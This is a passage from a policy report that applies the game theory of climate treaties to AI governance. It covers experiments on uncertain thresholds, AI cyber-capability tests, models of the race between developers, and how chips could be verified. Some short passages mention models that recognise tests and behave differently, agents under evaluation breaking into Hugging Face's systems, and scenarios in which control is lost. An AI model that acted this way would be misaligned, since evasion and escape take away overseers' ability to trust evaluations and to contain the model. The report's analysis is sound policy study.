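Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and nine students have bought 15 chips each. The tenth student's 15 chips would cost €6 and return €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. Without them the group falls short and the student loses €15, so buying them is better. Buying even one chip fewer would save €0.95 but lose the student €15 for certain. No student gains by buying fewer chips if the others buy their share, so the students need only be confident that the others will do so, and talking beforehand helps with that.

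Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the other nine have bought 20 chips each. If the tenth student buys 20 too, the group is safe. Leaving out one €1 chip still saves €0.95, but it raises the chance of falling short by only one percentage point, which costs the student an average of €0.15. So the student leaves it out, and for the same reason leaves out the other nine €1 chips.

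All ten students can do this sum. If each buys only the ten cheap chips, the group has just 100 chips and is sure to lose. Even a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer, so a selfish student who expects the group to lose would buy none. In practice, more than a third of the students bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which helps explain why the averages were well above zero.

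The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the threshold lies within a range *R* chips wide, leaving out one expensive chip costs the student an average of *X*/*R*, where *X* is the loss from falling short. It saves *c* − *b*, the price of the chip minus the buyer's own return from it. Students therefore have a selfish reason to keep their side of the bargain only if

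*R* ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*) = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students.

| Threshold | Average cost of leaving out one chip (saving: €0.95) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
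| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the formula predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and are not independent confirmation.

The formula also shows that a larger loss can make up for a more uncertain threshold. If falling short had cost each student €95 instead of €15, buying a full share would have made sense even if the threshold could have been anywhere from 100 to 200.

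### How far the results carry over

The students played only once, so they could not respond to what the others had done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game played by 240 people in Western Australia. They played in groups of six, and each player started with $40. If a group had paid in too little by the end, its members lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine groups in ten reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three groups in ten paid in $120.

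Other groups began with the same wide range and learned halfway through that it had narrowed, as if scientists had detected an early warning. Narrowing the range to $84–156 raised the number of groups that paid in $120 from three in ten to only four in ten. When the range narrowed to $108–132, seven in ten did, though with so few groups the difference from three in ten could be chance. Only two of those ten groups paid in the $132 that would have made them safe.

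The effect was in the same direction as in the 2012 result, but smaller. Groups facing the widest range paid in $101 on average, compared with $119 for groups that knew the threshold, whereas the German students had cut their purchases by half. Players in both experiments knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) found that cooperation fell further when players did not know the odds either, which is closer to governments' situation.

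Students risking a few euros also differ from governments, which have industries and parliaments to satisfy. In climate negotiations, governments set a goal of 2°C and then pledged too little to reach it. This fits the experiments well, but domestic politics could have produced the same pattern. The games establish that an uncertain threshold can block cooperation, but they are much weaker evidence of how many years such uncertainty has delayed any real negotiation.

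### Is the danger from AI real, and how large is it?

Eleven years passed between the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone and the report of the ozone hole. Evidence about AI arrives much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built harder tests, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

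*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models are capable of, which is more than the public can get them to do.

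There was also a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its assessment, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). By November California had sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its agents (Linford, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, 2026).

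This evidence makes it hard to argue that the danger is purely theoretical, but its eventual size is uncertain. The UN panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent on most versions of the question, but more than a third of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher.

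This disagreement about the size of the danger could be a more serious obstacle for AI than it was in the laboratory. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to the students, but their smallest possible loss, €10, was still nearly twice the net cost of a fair share, and they all faced the same odds. A student who thought there was less than a 35 per cent chance of any loss would have done better to keep the money. A government that regards AI catastrophe as remote, and expects large gains from leading in AI, is in that student's position. A government that fears extinction might accept strict limits even if it put the odds at 1 per cent.

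### Nothing to measure

Scientists can measure the ozone and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but AI has no equivalent quantity, so researchers rely on tests. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes several ways in which these tests can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers during training. Several models may score so close to full marks that the test no longer distinguishes them. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

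Tests can also fail to show that a threshold is near. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time and the next model passed every time, so the results showed no gradual improvement. No one knows which capability, at which level, would make a disaster likely. The danger threshold could be several model generations away, or companies may already have crossed it in their laboratories. This range is much wider than the one in the experiment where the German students failed.

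An incident reduces the scientific uncertainty very little. The breach at Hugging Face showed that agents can escape their tests, but it did not show how much more capable they would have to be before nobody could stop them.

### Two fast panels with nobody to report to

Governments have set up two bodies to assess AI. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes a report that the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. The report's second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each named a representative. The other body is a UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members under a resolution of August 2025.

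| | Main audience | Full assessment | Governments approve the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone panels | Parties to the Montreal Protocol, who can tighten its limits | At least every four years | No |
| IPCC | All governments, including climate negotiators | Every six to seven years | Yes, the summary line by line |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the AI summits | Yearly, with updates in between | No |
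| UN panel on AI | A yearly UN dialogue on AI governance | Yearly, with briefs in between | No |

Both AI bodies are far quicker than the IPCC but still slow compared with AI development. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began publishing updates because a yearly report could not keep up. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before any model completed even AISI's easier attack.

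The AI panels gain some of their speed by giving up authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments endorse the IPCC's summaries, but no government has had to endorse the AI panels' findings.

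Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and that policies based on the panel's work will repeat the omission.

The bigger difference from ozone is that the AI panels have no treaty to inform, so their influence is hard to find. Twenty-one governments called for mandatory testing the day after the UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach, but one day is too short for the brief to have shaped a text that so many governments had to approve. The breach itself probably influenced the governments more.

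### Could governments agree on a threshold instead?

If no natural threshold is known, governments could choose one. A treaty might bar a developer from releasing a model that has a specified capability, or training it further, until outside experts have approved the safeguards. Similarly, the parties to the Bering Sea pollock treaty agreed in advance how many fish there must be before anyone may catch them.

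OpenAI has used a threshold of this kind for its own models. Under its safety policy, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold and declared the new safeguards good enough for release.

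Within days, and before the evidence was conclusive, the threshold changed what OpenAI did, which is more than most environmental warnings have achieved. But the delay lasted only a few weeks, and OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the main tests and decided when it had done enough.

Outside evaluators also differed on how capable the model was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's attacks succeeded against some targets but not fully hardened ones, whereas AISI's results in December supported the "Critical" rating. The two evaluations used different targets, so both may be right. In a treaty dispute, however, each government could cite the evaluation that suited its own companies, just as Europe and the United States each favoured the CFC controls that suited theirs.

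An agreed threshold also lacks the penalty that made the known threshold work in the laboratory. Students who fell short of 150 chips automatically lost €15, whereas a country whose company crosses an agreed capability threshold may lose nothing and may gain a better model. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty where no reliable natural penalty exists, and give the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example. Without penalties, a capability threshold would probably work no better than the 2°C goal.

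Agreeing on a trigger in advance could still save time. Governments can agree on one more easily before they know whose model will reach it first, just as they closed the central Arctic to fishing before anyone fished there. That opportunity has largely gone for cyberattacks, since OpenAI says Astra has already crossed the threshold, but it remains for capabilities that no model yet has. The treaty would need something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule to update its tests, because a test that took five months to build may be useless the first time anyone runs it.

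### Waiting to learn more

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since early rules may address the wrong danger and limits on AI would delay the medical and scientific benefits that the panel also describes. Governments also learn more by waiting on AI than they did by waiting on climate, because each year brings so much new evidence about AI.

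Whether waiting makes sense depends on what could happen in the meantime. Suppose that limits on AI would cost 10, that there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and that researchers will know the truth in two years. Acting now costs 10. If the danger cannot strike within two years, governments can wait and pay the 10 only if the danger proves real, an average of 0.5. But if a real danger has a 30 per cent chance of striking before then, the average cost of waiting is

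5% × (30% × 1,000 + 70% × 10) ≈ 15

Acting now is then cheaper. The two options break even when that chance is about 19 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic and still disagree about waiting, because one thinks the danger is near and the other far off. Experts also disagree about how near it is. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI to be able to train its own successors as early as the summer of 2027.

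The example assumes that limits would work and that the truth will be clear in two years. It also counts the full cost of limits even if governments later lift them. A temporary ban can expire, as the Arctic fishing ban may after sixteen years, but a company can't recall a model it has released for anyone to download. That difference favours early limits on at least the steps that nobody can undo.

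Uncertainty can be a reason to act. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) showed in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that when damage grows faster than warming, greater uncertainty about the warming means greater expected damage. If damage equals the square of the temperature rise, a rise known to be 3°C does 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 1°C or 5°C does 13 on average. The same would hold for AI if harm grows faster than capability. This is plausible, but nobody has a scale on which to check it.

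UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew the same conclusion when he launched the panel's report in July, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). But an uncertain threshold makes restraint more valuable to the world while weakening each country's own incentive to exercise it.

Scientific uncertainty contributed to a twelve-year delay in starting climate talks. It will probably delay the start of AI talks for less time, because tests and incidents now give governments a new reason to negotiate every few months. But it is likely to slow agreement on strict limits at least as much as it did for climate, because better tests will not show where the danger threshold lies. Governments that wait for scientists to find the threshold may find out where it is only after crossing it.

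## Free riding: the treaty model and the race to build AI

In the two-country example in the first section, each country did better by not cutting pollution, whatever the other did. Economists have extended that reasoning to treaties among many countries, and their simplest model predicts that only a handful will act. Frontier AI has few serious competitors, so the model's prediction is more hopeful there. But a country that breaks an AI agreement may gain a lasting lead over the others as well as avoid the burden of complying, so AI agreements call for a different kind of model.

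### The smallest agreement that holds

No court or world government can force a state to keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) treats this as the essential feature of environmental agreements and studies self-enforcing ones, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A stripped-down version of the model has *N* countries. Each can pay *c* to cut pollution, which gives every country, including itself, a benefit of *b*. Because *b* is less than *c*, no country acts alone. If *k* countries sign a treaty and act, each member gets *kb* − *c* and each outsider gets *kb*. The members act only if this leaves them no worse off than doing nothing, so they need

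*kb* ≥ *c*

The stable agreement has the smallest number of members that meets this condition. Suppose there are 100 countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 3.5.

| Members | What they do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing, because 3 is less than 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Cut | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Cut | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | Cut | 96.5 | – |

Four countries join the treaty and 96 stay out, and none would gain by switching. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. A larger treaty would not last, because the other members would keep cutting if one left, so each would gain by leaving. A member of the full treaty, for example, gets 96.5 but would get 99 by leaving. The four-country agreement achieves only 4 per cent of the total gain from full cooperation.

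A trade penalty can change this. If every other country has joined, a country that stays out saves *c* and forgoes *b*, so joining is better once the penalty exceeds *c* − *b*, which is 2.5 here. With a penalty of 3, a country that left the full treaty would get 96, compared with 96.5 if it stayed.

A treaty enforced by trade restrictions is harder to start, because a few members cannot do much damage to an outsider's trade. Suppose each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.05. A country then gains by joining only when more than 50 others have already joined. Below that number the treaty shrinks back to four members, and above it the treaty grows to include everyone. *Earth stewardship* describes the Montreal Protocol's trade threat as turning a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, into a coordination problem. It also cites William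 Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits unavailable to outsiders. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before a treaty takes effect helps it start, since no country bears the cost until enough others have joined.

Later models have relaxed most of the original assumptions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this work. The early models typically produced agreements of two or three countries. Economists have since added side payments, links to other issues and punishments to try to enlarge the agreement. They have also assumed more foresight, so that a government thinking of leaving considers who might follow. Some versions allow a stable treaty that includes every country, while in others large treaties form only when the members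 have little to contribute. Grabisch and colleagues themselves find that charging countries for leaving can make the stable group larger. With so many variants, the theory is better at explaining why deep cooperation is difficult than at predicting how many countries will join a particular treaty.

### Why small numbers help, and why they may not be enough

In the simple model, the size of the stable agreement depends on *c* and *b*, not on how many countries exist. Four members out of 100 is a failure, but if only four countries mattered, the same agreement would include all of them. A treaty also passes the test in the two-country example from the first section. Each country's cut cost it 6 and gave both countries 4 each, and twice 4 is more than 6. If one country quits, the other quits too, and each country's payoff falls from 2 to 0. The example seemed hopeless only because each country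 chose once and could not respond to the other.

AI looks more like the two-country case. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the United States and China the two dominant actors in AI development, and a handful of companies build the strongest models. A treaty would need other states eventually, but most of them would give up little by joining.

The hopeful result assumes that the other side can respond before a country that leaves has gained much. A country that quits a pollution treaty saves some money until the others stop cutting pollution too, but one that secretly resumes AI development might use that time to build a lead its rival can never close. A free rider also wants others to keep acting, while a country racing to build AI gains at the others' expense, and gains more the longer they hold back. Unlike CFCs, the most capable AI has no harmless substitute.

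*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, sets out this contrast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most tasks. Overfishing eventually destroys the catch, while a lead in AI may grow with use. Countries make climate policy over many rounds and can punish each other in the next one, but the race to AGI may have only one round. The argument fits the pollock fishery in the Bering Sea, where governments agreed once there was little left to catch. It fits climate less well, because countries are still tempted to leave emissions cuts to others after decades of accumulating damage.

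### How much of the race is free riding?

Companies racing towards more capable AI are also free riding in one respect. Each bears only part of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals and everyone else. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates this free riding from the contest to arrive first. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

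| What drives the three companies | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding and the prize for speed | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Free riding only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Either motive alone produces a much slower race than the two together. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize. It is therefore hard to say how much each motive contributes, because the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent, but removing it after free riding closes only 39 per cent.

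These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the gap, averaged over the two orders, down from 65. But a treaty that dealt only with free riding, for instance by making companies pay for the harm they cause, would leave much of the race in place.

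### When a race turns into a problem of trust

An unsafe AI system could also harm the country that built it. Whether that danger is enough to stop a race depends on how it compares with the benefit of winning.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research institute RAND, compares the payoffs for two countries that each develop AGI either carefully or fast. Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second 20, and that a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating a fast one. If both are careful, each expects 60. If one speeds up alone, it expects 84, minus the harm it expects from the danger that its haste creates for both.

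Speeding up therefore gains a country 24 before counting the danger. If the danger does each country less than 24 in harm, each will race whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is more than 24, neither wants to speed up first, so it is stable for both to be careful. But it is also stable for both to race, because a country whose rival is already racing faces the danger anyway and might as well improve its chances. This last step assumes that a second racer adds no further danger. If it added a lot, a country would gain less by racing in response.

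Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty were "fanciful" because either side could too easily break out of it and win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes and disputes this argument. The post assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that whoever builds it may lose control of it and destroy both sides. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country whose rival has stopped expects to gain from building only if it puts the risk of losing control below 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing.

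The fear of losing affects how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a loss of control −90, and the risk of losing control is 12 per cent.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −19.6, B gets −2 |
| **A builds** | A gets −2, B gets −19.6 | A gets −10.8, B gets −10.8 |

Each country wants to pause if the other does. But A loses far more by pausing while B builds than by building while B pauses, so it should pause only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that B will. At a risk of 20 per cent, A needs to be only 44 per cent sure. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout therefore still matters just above the threshold, where an agreement is possible but fragile.

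In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could still tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

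### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A race carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control, based on surveys of AI researchers, and a pause carries none. The choice also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how unpredictable the contest is, and how bad a loss of control would be. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these thresholds, where 1 is the value of winning safely.

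| Type of race | Loss of control must cost at least this much for a state to pause if its rival does | To pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above the higher threshold, each pauses whatever the other does. Neither threshold is hard to meet for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction.

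A joint pause is harder to arrange when one state is ahead. In the model, a leader with a four-in-five chance of winning will agree to pause at almost any level of harm from losing control. The other state will agree only if that harm is 3.1 or more, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Diplomacy in 2026 looks more like the reverse, since the United States is ahead but resists global rules that China says it wants. The American government may rate the danger much lower than the model requires, or China's statements may not reflect what it would accept.

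The model understates what states would lose by pausing. In the model, when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the full prize safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. But a long moratorium would postpone medical and economic benefits, and some leaders would not expect to be in office when it ended. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the United States turned against international rules. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

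### Slowing down without a treaty

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether two rival firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. They assume that each firm can change its speed at any time and that safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster can strike only when the most capable AI model exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

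Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. If the danger beyond the line is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the cutoffs for the rate of disaster are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep to the safe pace set by safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep to that pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a permanent race is no longer stable. If safety research sped up to three quarters of top speed, both cutoffs would halve, so the firms could cooperate at a lower rate of disaster. Faster safety research would then help an agreement as well as making the models safer.

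This result holds only if the firms know where the safety line is, which governments and companies don't. It also depends on where the firms start. A leader already far beyond the line keeps racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long. If firms can hide new models for long enough before releasing them, cooperation in the middle range fails, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival notices.

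In an earlier model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. Slow detection can also make an endless race self-sustaining in this model. Unless detection becomes very fast, speeding it up can make firms less willing to stop first, because each may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

### What the companies want

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics replied that government limits might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The executives may be acting out of self-interest, but DuPont also had self-interested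 reasons for supporting the ozone treaty, which still helped the ozone layer.

The companies' promises so far do not limit speed. On 29 September 2026 five large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. Extra safety work could even lead companies to move faster. In Gan's model, when companies must raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, they also increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but a common limit on speed would reduce it far more.

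*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, and that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Companies in that situation might welcome a binding limit that none would adopt alone.

According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, most states hesitate to regulate AI for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and the states with the most power over AI have the least interest in restraining it. Some frontier companies have publicly supported slowing down, which weakens the argument that limits would sacrifice a national industry. But none of them has agreed to stop while a foreign rival continues.

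### Sharing the benefits and withholding the chips

The Montreal Protocol's fund paid poorer countries for the cost of changing equipment. A side payment for AI would have to compensate countries for giving up a chance to win. In the RAND example, if second place were worth 60 instead of 20, the gain from speeding up alone would fall from 24 to 12, and a smaller shared danger would be enough to make mutual care stable. Access to the leader's models, medicines or revenue could make second place worth more. Just Security cites the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promised countries the peaceful uses of nuclear technology if they did not use it to make weapons.

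A country might have to hold back now in exchange for benefits that its rival would share only after winning, when nobody could force the rival to share them. Payments made in advance are more credible than such a promise. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a scheme in which refunds from a common fund reward countries for joining, staying in and complying. A similar fund for AI could help bring in states without frontier models, but probably no sum would compensate the United States or China for coming second.

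Chips are the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade measures. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Denying chips to an outsider penalises it and also lowers its chance of winning the race. In the RAND example, if denying the outsider chips raised the careful country's chance of winning from 20 to 40 per cent, the outsider's gain from speeding up would fall from 24 to 8.

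A country could escape Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty, but China cannot currently escape American chip controls by accepting limits on AI, because the controls are meant to preserve an American lead. They would give China a reason to join an AI agreement only if the United States offered to relax them in return. But China would then get the chips it would need to break the agreement, a problem Montreal did not have with refrigerators. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a partial solution, a security processor built into each chip that could enforce agreed rules on how the chip is used. China would have to trust that the United States could not use the same mechanism to switch off China's chips.

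Chip access also gives outsiders little power over the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and it becomes less effective as China learns to make its own. *The Closing Window* therefore urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated while they still can, so that restraint remains possible if they decide they need it.

### A slow start and perhaps a quick finish

The temptation to race will probably delay talks on AI limits more than free riding delayed talks on climate. Free riders could attend every climate conference and pledge little, but a government that believes it is winning a race has a reason to refuse even to discuss limits. The American position through most of 2026 fits that description.

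Once both governments believed the danger outweighed the prize, they could reach an agreement quickly. Only two states would have to agree at first, instead of nearly two hundred, and they would not need to settle who pays for decades of emissions. Beliefs about danger can also change faster than the cost of replacing a coal industry. A serious accident might change them within weeks, though it could equally convince each side that it must build safe AI before the other does.

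Governments that race now and decide to cooperate later might be too late. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between two AI powers holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that careful development also pays better than racing. At present it probably doesn't, since companies earn more by releasing stronger models sooner. Racing is therefore likely to use up the years when an agreement would be easiest to keep, leaving governments to negotiate when either side might be months from a decisive lead.

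## Verification: what could be checked in an AI agreement

Governments signed the ozone and whaling treaties without inspectors to catch cheats. They are less likely to take that risk with frontier AI, because a country that secretly kept developing it could gain a lead its rivals never made up. How easily anyone could catch such a country depends on what the agreement limits.

### What an agreement might limit

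| Limit on | What somebody must observe | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the processing used to train a model | How many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are doing | Foreign inspectors, satellites, chip makers |
| Capabilities | How well the developer's real model does on agreed tests | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Deployment | Which model is running, for whom and with what safeguards | Data-centre inspectors, cloud companies, customers |
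| Safety practice | Whether the developer ran the tests and took the precautions it promised | Auditors, employees |

Many proposed treaties start with training compute, because it takes chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders can count. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and a limit on capabilities would be closer to what governments care about. Testers would then have to make sure that the developer had not given them a weaker model, and they would need good tests. According to the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

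Deployment is only partly visible. Anyone can query a public model, but outsiders cannot see a company running thousands of copies for its own research. Detailed rules on AI in weapons would face severe political obstacles, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*.

Checking safety practice mostly means checking records. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways independent auditors can check. Domestic auditors could do much of this work, but each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's auditors. The UN's scientific advisers warn in *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

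An agreement could also require advance notice of large training runs without limiting them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes one under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size before it began. Inspectors would still have to count chips.

### Counting the chips

TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all frontier AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A register of chips could therefore start at the factory:

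1. The factory gives each chip a number and reports it.
2. Whoever sells or moves the chip reports its new owner and location.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and look for a random sample of the numbers.
4. Cameras and guards at the gates make sure that chips do not leave between visits.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 5 per cent of the chips from a site. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. They therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, however large the site is.

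*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the proposed checks and estimates how soon each could be ready. It estimates that a register and physical counts could begin in under a year. The millions of chips already sold are harder to register than new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building it is in, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

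Servers could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which is enough to tell Texas from Shanghai. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years, because current chips are probably too easy for a government to tamper with.

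American export controls may test some of these checks before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video tours of data centres, directed by an auditor, and short-notice demands that a buyer send back a particular chip.

### Finding hidden data centres

A register covers only chips that somebody has declared or traced. How much a hidden site matters depends on its size and on the treaty's cap, which is usually a total number of operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements whose caps on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵, by outside estimates. The table gives each site's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second.

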